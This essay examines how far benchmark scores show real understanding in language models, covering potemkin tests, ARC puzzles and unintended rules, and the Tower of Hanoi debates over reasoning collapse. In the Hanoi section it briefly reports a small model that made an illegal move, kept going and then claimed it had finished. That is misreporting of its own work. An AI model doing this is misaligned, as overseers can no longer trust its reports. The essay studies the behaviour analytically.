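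The average score was 0.22, which means the models contradicted themselves 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time, compared with 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and less than 2% for o3-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model. A low score doesn't show that a model is right, since one that always wrote and accepted 5-8-5 haikus would be perfectly consistent.

A second automatic test started from questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and produce a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then graded both versions, and the researchers counted every unexpected grade as a potemkin. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, then marked that answer wrong.

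The average rate was 0.62, or 31% of grades before doubling. Mancoridis and colleagues describe this as a lower bound, because an unexpected grade shows a misunderstanding in either the answer or the grading, and the test misses some errors when the model accepts its own wrong answer. But the bound applies to misunderstandings only if every unexpected grade comes from a misunderstanding. A model may also overlook a subtle error because it reads carelessly or tends to approve whatever it is shown, and a model that approved everything would score 1. o3-mini almost never contradicted itself in the first test, but a third of its grades in this one were unexpected, which suggests that the task measures something besides incoherent concepts.

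### Newer models and incomplete lists

These rates may not hold for GPT-5 or its successors. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) provides more recent evidence from a related task, with models including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers gave each model 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one version the model judged each word separately, and in the other it had to list all the words that satisfied the rule. A program could work out the right answers exactly, so the labels weren't open to dispute.

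They scored the results with F1, which falls when a model leaves out correct words or includes wrong ones:

F1 = 2c / (l + t),

where c is the number of correct words listed, l is the number of words listed and t is the number that belong on the list. A model that listed four of six correct words and nothing else would score 8 / 10 = 0.8.

With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 scored 0.93 when judging words and 0.67 when listing them. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.96 and 0.88. When Chen and colleagues allowed a little reasoning, GPT-5.1's score for listing rose to 0.98, about the same as its score for judging, and Opus reached 0.96. The models already had the rule and could apply it to single words, but without reasoning they couldn't go through the words one by one before answering.

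Smaller Qwen2.5 models were much better at stating a rule than at following it. The smallest, with three billion parameters, scored 0.26 when it listed the words itself, but 0.999 when it wrote the rule as a short program that the researchers ran on the same words. The prompt had already stated the rule, so the model had to do little more than translate it into code. But a tester who accepted the program as proof of understanding would have counted many of the model's mistakes in listing the words as potemkins.

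Reasoning was less effective when the models wrote tests for computer programs. GPT-5.1 and Opus were good at judging whether a solution to a programming problem was correct, with F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.93. Yet the tests they wrote accepted only 36% and 44% of correct solutions, often because models added requirements that weren't in the problem. On a sample of 80 problems, reasoning raised the F1 score of Opus's tests from 0.65 to 0.86, still below its score for judging. GPT-5.1's score fell from 0.56 to 0.48, a change small enough to be due to chance.

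Lack of reasoning might also explain some of the failures in the potemkin study, since six of its seven models answered without a long chain of thought. The results for the seventh, DeepSeek-R1, only partly support this explanation. It got 9% of the game theory classifications wrong, the lowest error rate of any model, but it failed 52% of the editing tasks, compared with 36% for DeepSeek-V3, which is from the same company and doesn't reason at length.

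### Grammar that models use but can't judge

Models can also do better at using a rule than at answering questions about it, as Hu and Frank found with English grammar. Chen and Jumelet (October 2026) made a similar comparison in 101 languages in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many details remain to be worked out" and the same sentence with "remains". In the direct test, a model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. In the explicit test, it had to say which sentence was correct.

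They call the difference in accuracy the inarticulate gap. The eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 79% on the direct test and 57% on the explicit one, where guessing would give 50%. The gap was about five points for Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and two points for the 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 scored higher on the explicit test (82%) than on the direct one (76%).

Training partly caused that reversal. Before its developers trained it to follow instructions, Gemma 4 scored 86% on the direct test and 84% on the explicit one, so the later training lowered the first score much more than the second. Chen and Jumelet tested only agreement, such as between subjects and verbs, with reasoning switched off. They tested no frontier models, so the results don't show whether the gap persists in systems like GPT-5.

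### Missing understanding or separate skills

We credit native speakers with understanding their language even if they can't explain its grammar. Using a rule, judging examples of it and stating it are different skills, and a person can be better at one than another. In people, these skills usually go together closely enough that one is good evidence of the others. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) argues that people developed the concept of understanding to identify those with robust competence, and that looking for good explainers is one way to find them. On this account, a good explanation is a sign of understanding but is distinct from it. The sign is less reliable for a language model, which was trained on so many definitions of a haiku that it can define the form without being able to count syllables.

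Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, apply this idea to the ABAB poem. They argue that many partly independent mechanisms inside a model contribute to each answer, so the ones that explain a rhyme scheme may differ from those that choose the next word of a poem. GPT-4o explained the scheme and recognised the bad rhyme, so they see some understanding despite its failure to write a correct one. Its choice of "soft" doesn't reveal whether the mechanism it needed was missing, inactive, misapplied or outweighed by others. They cite an experiment on balancing parentheses in which a model already had the ability, but other mechanisms outweighed it. Strengthening the more reliable mechanisms raised the model's accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

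This is a good reason not to infer from a failure that a model has no grasp of a concept, but it doesn't make the model more useful. If understanding means reliable success, a model that fails two fifths of fair tasks involving a concept doesn't understand it well, whatever the cause. But those failures don't settle whether it understands the concept in the sense of having the right internal model of it. Researchers can investigate that as in the word-listing experiment, by giving the model time to reason or changing the format and checking whether the failure disappears.

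Applying a concept may also require knowledge that defining it does not. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) deals with theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, feel and intend. An explicit question might ask where Anna thinks her keys are, and an applied one what she will do next. The paper defines the gap as

Δ = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions.

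Applied questions also draw on common sense and knowledge of causes, so a positive gap needn't mean that the model can't use what it knows about Anna's beliefs. A model that fails both kinds of question has a gap of zero, so the paper reports both accuracies as well as the difference.

The potemkin argument applies more strongly to knowledge tests such as MMLU than to tests of competition math or software repair. A model can answer many MMLU questions by recalling facts and definitions, but it can't solve AIME problems or repair software that way. GPT-5's best-known launch scores therefore already measured some ability to apply concepts. They are still weak evidence that a model can use the same concepts in other ways, as the gap between models' performance on AIME answers and olympiad proofs showed in March 2025.

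## Correct answers reached by unintended rules

A model can also reach a correct answer by a rule that the test's designers didn't intend. BERT did this when it used the word "not" to choose between statements, and so did the skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers. Researchers call this shortcut learning: a system picks up a feature that happens to predict the right answers in its examples, and it fails when the feature no longer predicts them. Scores don't reveal shortcuts, because a correct answer looks the same whichever rule produced it. The ARC puzzles are useful for studying shortcuts because each puzzle has a rule that its designer chose, and researchers can ask a solver to state the rule it used.

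### The ARC puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the second grid in each pair is a transformed version of the first. The solver must work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

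Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills from limited experience. He therefore built the ARC puzzles on knowledge he considered close to innate in people, such as the idea that a scene consists of objects, counting, and basic geometry. Solvers are also supposed to prefer simple rules to complicated ones. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) quotes his claim that ARC can measure "a humanlike form of general fluid intelligence" and allow fair comparisons between people and machines.

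Language models did poorly on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, for years. A 2024 competition offered $600,000 for a score above 85%, and the best program reached about 54%. Soon afterwards, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at low effort and 88% at high effort on a different set of 100 puzzles. People averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set, although *ARC Prize 2025* reports scores of 97% and 98% for two people who tried the original private puzzles. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains the tests.

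ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder puzzles. The winning score in its annual competition, where programs must run offline, rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. In this entry, several copies of an open model separately write and test programs that might perform the transformation, and a further step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The competition scores only the final grids, so a program that fits the examples for the wrong reason still earns credit whenever its answer is right.

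ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with small turn-based games that have no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% in the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%, according to Faisal. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a second setup that preserves its reasoning from one move to the next. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the second setup is arguably the fairer comparison with them.

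This test measures speed of learning as well as success. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares an earlier version of Astra with about 500 members of the public. With its reasoning preserved, the model needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. Players are also less likely to keep an unintended rule in a game than in a static puzzle, because they can test it on the next move. Frieder's agents do this deliberately and keep files of the rules they have confirmed and ruled out. ARC Prize nonetheless says that Astra's result isn't proof of artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed goals and predictable mechanics. Its next test, planned for early 2027, will require solvers to come up with new ideas.

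### Rules and answers on ConceptARC

Beger and colleagues tested whether high scores on such puzzles came from the abstractions the designers intended. They used ConceptARC, a simpler collection built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, which makes 480 tasks. The researchers asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the finished grid and a rule in plain English. They compared these with answers and rules that people had given in an earlier study.

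The team then sorted the rules by hand. An intended rule captures the designer's idea, an unintended rule fits the examples in some other way, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit them. When four people independently sorted 192 of the rules, pairs of them agreed about 85% of the time on average.

In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects and leave the others in place. One person wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Claude's rule was nearly the same, with "colored regions" instead of objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. It fitted every example only because the top and bottom objects happened to come first in that order. o3's rule was to remove every object of the smallest size, which didn't fit all the examples.

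To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose an example grid contains four objects with 4, 9, 7 and 5 cells, from top to bottom, and the test grid contains objects with 8, 3, 9 and 5 cells.

| Rule | Removed from the example | Removed from the test grid |
|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom objects (the person and Claude) | 4 and 5 | 8 and 5 |
| The first two by size, then colour number (Gemini) | 4 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
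| Every object of the smallest size (o3) | 4 | 3 |

The example rules out o3's proposed rule, but both Gemini's rule and the intended one fit it. Gemini's rule led to a wrong answer on the actual puzzle.

An unintended rule can also go unnoticed because it gives the right answer. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Researchers usually give models the grids as text, with each colour coded as a number from 0 to 9. Claude's rule was to take the least frequent values, sort them and return the second smallest. This correctly returns 5 for a row coded 2, 5, 7, but it would also return 5 for 5, 2, 7, where the middle colour is 2. The rule happened to work on the puzzle's real test grid, so a test that marked only the output grids would have given Claude full credit.

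When the puzzles were presented as text and o3 used a moderate amount of reasoning, it got 77.1% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. When the models could also run Python code, o3 scored 75.6%, Gemini 60.4% and Claude 55.0%. In that setting, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure was about 28% for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

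Converting o3's published percentages into numbers of tasks shows how much the choice of rule mattered.

| o3's rule | Right grid | Wrong grid |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 264 | 11 |
| Unintended | 76 | 61 |
| Incorrect | 23 | 42 |
| Unclear or missing | 0 | 3 |

When o3 stated the intended rule, its grid was right 96% of the time, compared with only 55% when it stated an unintended rule. Gemini's figures are almost the same, at 95% and 54%. The unintended rules had all worked on the examples, but many failed on the next grid. Hard puzzles may explain some of the difference, since they could make a model more likely both to produce an unintended rule and to misapply a good one.

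### When the puzzles are images

The models did far worse when they saw the puzzles as pictures. Without tools, none of the three got more than 7% of the grids right. With tools, o3 got 29.2% right, probably because it could use image-processing software. Yet o3 stated the intended rule in 40.0% of the tasks. The table compares the two measures for all three models with tools. The rates of intended rules on text are calculated from the published percentages.

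| Model | Right grid, text | Intended rule, text | Right grid, images | Intended rule, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

On images, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. Beger and colleagues found such perceptual errors in about half of the o3 answers they could assess and in 77% of Gemini's. Judging the models by their scores alone would have underestimated how well they reasoned about the pictures.

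On text, accuracy overstates how well o3 and Gemini found the intended rules, but not how well Claude did. o3's accuracy was more than 20 points higher than Claude's, although the two stated the intended rule equally often. A small part of this gap came from Claude's answers in the wrong format, and accepting those would have raised its accuracy to 59.2%. Most of the rest came from o3 being better at turning rules of every kind into correct grids.

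### How far the comparison with people holds

People in the earlier study saw coloured pictures, whereas the models' best results came from grids of numbers. Nobody looking at a red square and a blue one would think to sort them by colour code. People working from the numbers might have found some of the same shortcuts, but no one has tested this. Beger and colleagues accept the point but reply that other researchers had used scores on the numerical version as evidence of humanlike abstraction. This is a fair criticism of those claims, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between o3 and people is due to the format.

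They also ran a small test of how much models depend on the numbers, replacing each digit with a symbol, such as "?" for 1 and "&" for 2, which leaves every puzzle logically unchanged. GPT-5.2's average over two attempts fell from 79% to 65% on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers infer that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model too closely to the usual format. Alternatively, models may read rows of punctuation less reliably than rows of digits in any task. Repeating the test with letters instead of symbols would help separate the two explanations.

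The data on human rules are also incomplete. The earlier study collected no rules for wrong answers, and 18.8% of the rules for right answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If those resembled the rest, about 9% of people's correct answers rested on an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 27% of o3's. The missing data could account for nearly all of that gap only if every unclassified rule was unintended or incorrect, which would raise the human figure to 26%.

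A model's stated rule may also differ from whatever produced its grid. In more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the rule described the grid, even when the grid was wrong. That makes the rule a reasonable guide, though the model could still have worked out the grid another way. The rules also varied between attempts. When each model tried 48 tasks three times, its rule fell into the same category all three times on only slightly more than half of the tasks. The percentages therefore describe a model's tendencies, and the rule it gave for a particular puzzle may have been one of several it could have given.

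All three models date from the first half of 2025, and the researchers didn't test them at their highest reasoning settings. Nobody has published a similar analysis of the rules behind the ARC-AGI-2 scores of late 2026.

### Ten test grids for each rule

A simpler way to catch an unintended rule is to test each puzzle on more grids. The puzzle about top and bottom objects shows why, because Gemini's rule would have passed on any grid where the outer objects were also the smallest. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote software that generates new puzzles for the 16 concepts by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action, for example "recolour whatever is inside the rectangle". They made 1,600 puzzles, each with three worked examples and ten test grids, and checked them all by hand.

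The study tested eight open-weight models, whose parameters are published for anyone to use. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.2%.

If the model had an independent 63.5% chance of getting each grid right, it would solve all ten in about 0.635^10 ≈ 1% of puzzles. It solved all ten more than 20 times as often, so its correct answers cluster within certain puzzles. The natural explanation is that the model finds the rule of some puzzles and then applies it reliably. Differences in difficulty would also produce clustering, since small grids are easier to fill in without a mistake.

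In the remaining 70% of puzzles, the model solved between one and nine grids per puzzle, and on average it got 58% of them right. It could have used unintended rules that work on only some grids, or it could have made mistakes applying the intended rules. Distinguishing between these explanations would require inspecting each rule, as Beger and colleagues did.

Faulty puzzles are unlikely to explain most of the failures. For 68.9% of the puzzles, every test grid had a correct answer from at least one model, so the three examples contained enough information to solve them. The models did best on concepts that depend on position, such as finding the centre (83% for Qwen3.5-27B), and worst on counting (33%) and on judging whether objects are the same (36%).

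Mondorf and colleagues, who also studied the models' internal representations of the puzzles, left out closed models such as GPT-5 so that others could reproduce their results. Their figures therefore can't show how consistent the best models of late 2026 are. Even among the open models, accuracy rose quickly from one generation to the next. The older Qwen3-32B, though slightly larger than Qwen3.5-27B, solved only 10.5% of the grids.

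### Other uses of the same rule

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) borrowed the idea of potemkins to test newer closed models. They gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Besides solving each puzzle, a model had to write the rule as a program, judge whether five new pairs of grids followed it, create a pair of its own, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

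The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way but passed all five additional tests on only 21% to 58%. Part of that drop comes from requiring five passes instead of one. To measure the effect of changing the task, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had previously passed everything. The five different tests exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, and repeating a single kind of test five times did so in 20.2%, so repetition alone would have exposed most of these failures.

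The three researchers also looked at cases where a model wrote a program that solved the puzzle's examples and test but then made a mistake elsewhere. The mistaken answer matched the program's output only 21.1% of the time, which they take as evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. But low agreement was almost inevitable, since a wrong answer will conflict with any program that implements the right rule. The cases of agreement are more revealing, because the program fitted everything the model had been shown and the answer followed the program, yet the benchmark marked the answer wrong. At least some of these models were probably applying an unintended rule consistently.

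On 50 puzzles that the team wrote for the study, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time. The team checked only that at least one colleague could solve each puzzle in the ordinary way, so there is no human result for comparison. The team also ran all the models at low reasoning effort.

### Defects and valid alternatives

Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule, and people who write software for ARC have disagreed about what a puzzle's rule is. In one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, every example is a three-by-three grid with one grey cell in each row, and the position of the grey cell determines the row's new colour. One program for generating further examples keeps the grids at that size, while another allows wider grids and divides each row into three regions. Both fit the original examples. When *PotARCin* tested programs the models had written against the broader versions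 of the puzzles, accuracy fell to about 3%. This drop is poor evidence of misunderstanding, because the examples gave a solver little reason to expect the broader rules.

When a puzzle comes with more examples, fewer unintended rules fit them all. Mondorf and colleagues trained a very small network, with 18 million parameters, only on examples from their own puzzles. It solved all ten test grids in 2% of cases with three examples per puzzle and in 58.3% with 24, which was more than any of the large models managed with three. Extra data helps a network in several ways, but the result is consistent with many of the failures at three examples coming from unintended rules that those examples couldn't exclude.

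Some unintended rules are defects. A rule that depends on colour codes will fail if someone reassigns the codes, even though the puzzle stays the same. Claude identified the lowest shape in a three-dimensional stack as the one whose colour filled the smallest share of its bounding box. That has nothing to do with which shape is underneath, but it gave the right answer on all of that puzzle's test grids, so the flaw would have gone unnoticed even with a perfect score.

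Other rules are harder to judge. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to erase a magenta cell if it touched a black area connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues class this as a local substitute for the idea of containment. But checking for a path to the edge is a sound way to define "outside", and arguably a more precise one than most people could offer. The rule's weakness is that it erases only cells that touch the black area, so the middle of a solid three-by-three block outside the container would survive. A version that erased the whole block would be a valid alternative, even if no person would have phrased it that way.

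Whether an unintended rule matters also depends on the claim someone wants to make. Chollet designed ARC to measure a humanlike ability, so a model that solves the puzzles by sorting colour codes gives little support to the claim that it has that ability, however often it is right. For someone who only wants correct grids, the rule matters if it fails on grids they are likely to meet. Beger and colleagues accept that unfamiliar patterns can be an advantage in science, such as in predicting protein structures. They argue that shared concepts matter more when people work with a system, because people need to follow its explanations and anticipate what it will do.

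*The Illusion of Readiness* (2025) tested GPT-5 and other models on medical questions with the images removed, and the models often still chose the right answer. A high score on those questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can read a scan, though the result doesn't show that models ignore scans when they have them. A patient's age and symptoms may make one diagnosis much more likely than the others, and a good doctor would use that information too. Relying on it becomes a defect when the scan contradicts the usual diagnosis. A more direct test of whether a model uses the image is to keep the question's text and replace the image with one that makes a different option correct.

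## Reasoning on unfamiliar and longer problems

Someone who has learned to reverse a list can reverse lists of things they have never heard of, and long lists as well as short ones. Marcus argues that neural networks don't learn rules in this general way, and this is his explanation for why GPT-5 disappointed him. His argument has four steps:

1. Language and reasoning depend on universals, which are rules that hold for every item of a kind.
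2. Neural networks learn such rules only for items similar to their training examples. Marcus reported experiments in 1998 in which the networks of the time could not reliably extend a universal any further.
3. Today's language models have the same weakness. Marcus wrote that the Arizona State study had shown this "even in the latest, greatest models", and that an earlier study by Apple supported him too.
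4. The failures therefore follow from the design, so developers who build larger models of the same kind will keep falling short.

The first premise is fairly safe to assume. The second began as a finding about networks far smaller than today's. The third needs evidence about current models, and the fourth also requires that the weakness come from the design rather than from a model's size or training.

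### The Arizona State study

Nobody outside the companies that build frontier models knows exactly what the models were trained on, so it is hard to tell which problems are new to them. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training their own models from scratch on an artificial task. Each problem starts with a string of four letters, so there are 26^4 = 456,976 possible starting strings. An operation called F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, returning to A after Z. Another, F2, moves the first letter to the end. The model has to apply two operations and write the string after each one. Given APPL, F1 and F2, it should write NCCY and then CCYN.

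The standard model had about 68,000 parameters. It solved every problem of the kind it had practised, but almost none when the operations changed.

| Operations in training | Operations in the test | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| F1 F1 | F1 F1 | 100% |
| F1 F2, F2 F1 and F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 0.01% |
| F1 F2 | F1 F1 | 0% |
| F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 0% |

The 0.01% result is the most striking, because that model had practised both operations and every other way of combining them. It wrote the intermediate string correctly every time and then almost always gave the wrong answer, apparently by applying F2 instead of F1. Its few correct answers were probably coincidences, since F1 and F2 give the same result for 26 strings, one for each starting letter. Both turn ANAN into NANA, for example. These strings make up 0.006% of the total, which rounds to 0.01%.

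When a model that had practised only F1 followed by F2 had to apply F2 first, all its final answers were right, because the two operations give the same result in either order, but all its intermediate strings were wrong. Marking only the final answers would have made its generalisation look perfect. In a later version of the study, Zhao and colleagues added an operation that reverses the string, so that order mattered. Models that had learned the reversal and F2 in one order then got nothing right in the other.

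Changing the length of the problems was just as damaging. After training on four-letter strings, the model solved no problems with two, three, five or six letters. Given the five letters IGLLQ, it answered with four. Models that had practised two operations also failed when a problem required one or three.

The researchers also inserted, deleted or replaced parts of the prompt. Accuracy fell as they changed more of it, mainly when the changes affected the letters or the operations. But some of this drop doesn't show a weakness in the model, because no method of reasoning can recover a letter that has been deleted from the string.

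Some of the changes of task were also impossible to handle, because the prompts never explain what F1 and F2 mean. Neither a model nor a person who had practised only F2 could know what F1 does. The test with three practised combinations is fairer, but even there F2 had always followed F1 in training, so the unintended rule "after F1, apply F2" fitted every example.

Extra training with 0.015% of the new kind of data, or about 70 strings if the share refers to the full set, quickly solved the problem. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch because it widens the range of familiar problems without giving the model a general ability. But 70 is a small number of examples for a learner without definitions, who needs some to work out what a symbol means.

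### From small models to GPT-5

Marcus was wrong about which models the study covered. The original experiments used only models that the researchers had trained from scratch. The later version includes models of up to three billion parameters trained from scratch and two existing models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which the researchers trained further on the letter problems, but no frontier model. Larger size alone evidently didn't remove the weakness. On a new combination of familiar operations, LLaMA got 8.52% right and Qwen 0.01%. On problems with one or three operations, LLaMA got none right, and Qwen got 0.26% of those with three.

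These results are still weak evidence about GPT-5. The extra training used about three million examples in a single format (24,000 steps of 128 examples each). Such narrow training may teach a model to treat every similar prompt as the same task, whatever it could do before. A more relevant test would be to explain F1 and F2 in plain English to an unmodified model and then ask it for new combinations.

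Variety in training may also matter more than size. A model trained on three combinations of two operations has little basis for learning that operations can combine freely, whereas a frontier model has been trained on a very wide range of procedures. There is a hint of this effect in the study by Zhao and colleagues, whose model did better on new lengths when they arranged the training text to include a range of lengths.

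Other small networks have learned procedures that extend well beyond their training examples. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) describes models that learned to solve logic problems while storing intermediate results in an external memory. They could solve problems with 1,000 linked parts, far more than their training examples had, but they extended the Tower of Hanoi procedure much less well. The second premise of Marcus's argument therefore holds for some networks on some tasks, but not for neural networks in general.

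Zhao and colleagues also support their view with a theorem. Let R_train be a model's average error on its training examples, R_test its expected error on the test, and Δ the distance between the two kinds of data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where B is the largest possible error on one problem and n is the number of training examples. The right-hand side grows with Δ, but it is only an upper limit. A program that had learned the exact rule would make no errors at any distance, and it would still satisfy the inequality. A further theorem has the chance of success falling exponentially as problems become more novel, but its proof assumes from the start that each new element multiplies that chance by a number below one. Neither result shows that a language model has to fail on unfamiliar problems.

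The argument from distribution shift also needs an independent way to identify unfamiliar problems. If its supporters explain every success by supposing that the training data contained something similar, no result could count against the argument. Besides open mathematical problems, puzzles of adjustable size can be unfamiliar, because a larger puzzle keeps the same rules but needs a longer solution.

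### Apple's adjustable puzzles

Two months before GPT-5's release, researchers at Apple used such puzzles to test reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose four, each with a size N that they could increase:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** The solver moves N disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^N − 1 moves.
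- **Checker Jumping.** N red and N blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. This takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** The solver rearranges stacks of N blocks, moving only the top block of a stack.

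The main comparison was between models that reason at length and versions that don't, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on and off. Each model made 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and produce. A simulator checked every move.

On the easiest puzzles, models without long reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on puzzles of moderate difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds of model dropped to almost zero. For Tower of Hanoi, this happened at about eight disks.

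The reasoning models also wrote less as they approached the point of collapse, although they had plenty of tokens left. Claude often found the right solution to easy puzzles early and then explored wrong ones, while on the hardest puzzles it tended to settle on an early wrong answer.

Shojaee and colleagues then put a complete procedure for solving Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size, and a similar test with Checker Jumping gave the same result. They concluded that the models had failed to develop general reasoning ability, and that current methods might be facing fundamental barriers.

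### Impossible crossings and long answers

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its strongest point is that models received a zero on some river-crossing puzzles that have no solution. The Apple team had used a three-person boat for the larger puzzles, and puzzles with more than five pairs cannot be solved with a boat that size.

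Shojaee and colleagues removed the crossing puzzles with six or more pairs from a later version of their paper. They replied that their conclusion didn't depend on those puzzles, because most models already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 crossings.

Lawsen also argued that models fail on Tower of Hanoi because the answers are so long. One model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." But at about ten tokens per move, the solution takes 2,550 tokens for eight disks and about 41,000 for 12, and would not exceed the 64,000-token limit until 13 disks. Lawsen accepted that performance collapses with far fewer disks and suggested that models stop before they need to.

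That can't be the whole explanation, because the models made mistakes before they stopped. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. Srivastava and colleagues describe a similar error by a small model, Qwen3-4B, which made an illegal move at step 23 of a seven-disk puzzle, continued for another 40 moves, and then reported that it had finished.

Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and others were very accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a reliable estimate. The Apple team objects that the program is well known and probably appears in the training data. They compare the request to letting a student use software in an exam that tests integration by hand.

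Both sides' results suggest that these models knew how to solve Tower of Hanoi, and that their performance collapsed because they couldn't carry out the steps reliably. A model that can write a program to solve the puzzle has at least a usable description of the method, even if it memorised it. Supplying the method in the prompt also didn't help, as it should have if the obstacle had been not knowing it.

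Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep each answer short, they told the model the current position before each request and asked for only a few moves. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so answer length was not the only problem. Two copies of the model working together struggled from four disks, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

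On River Crossing, Gemini succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat had four places. A boat that size makes the puzzle easy, however many pairs there are. Two pairs cross, then one pair brings the boat back and collects the next pair. Nobody leaves their agent, and 100 pairs need 2 × 100 − 3 = 197 crossings. Success therefore shows that the model could repeat a simple procedure almost 200 times without a mistake.

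Gemini used the most tokens and had the lowest success rates on crossings with only four or five pairs and a three-place boat, which can't hold two complete pairs. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, as Lawsen had also argued.

Gemini had little trouble with crossings in two-person boats, which are possible with at most three pairs. The models the Apple team tested had mostly failed with three pairs, so their failure reflected their own limits, not those of reasoning models in general.

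### How small mistakes add up

A model can collapse on long puzzles even if it rarely makes a mistake. If each move is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing N disks without an error is

p^(2^N − 1).

The exponent roughly doubles with each extra disk, so a tiny error rate soon becomes decisive.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
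| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% | 66% |

If a model makes each move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 99.9% accuracy, its chance of a perfect solution drops from 77% with eight disks to 2% with 12. A graph of these results would look like a sudden loss of ability, even though the model would be equally good at every move.

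The same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates the task length at which a model's chance of success falls to one half. That length is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9%, and 6,931 at 99.99%. Going from 99% to 99.9% makes tasks ten times as long feasible, though the improvement may look minor on a test of single steps. A model can achieve the same gain by catching nine out of ten of its own mistakes.

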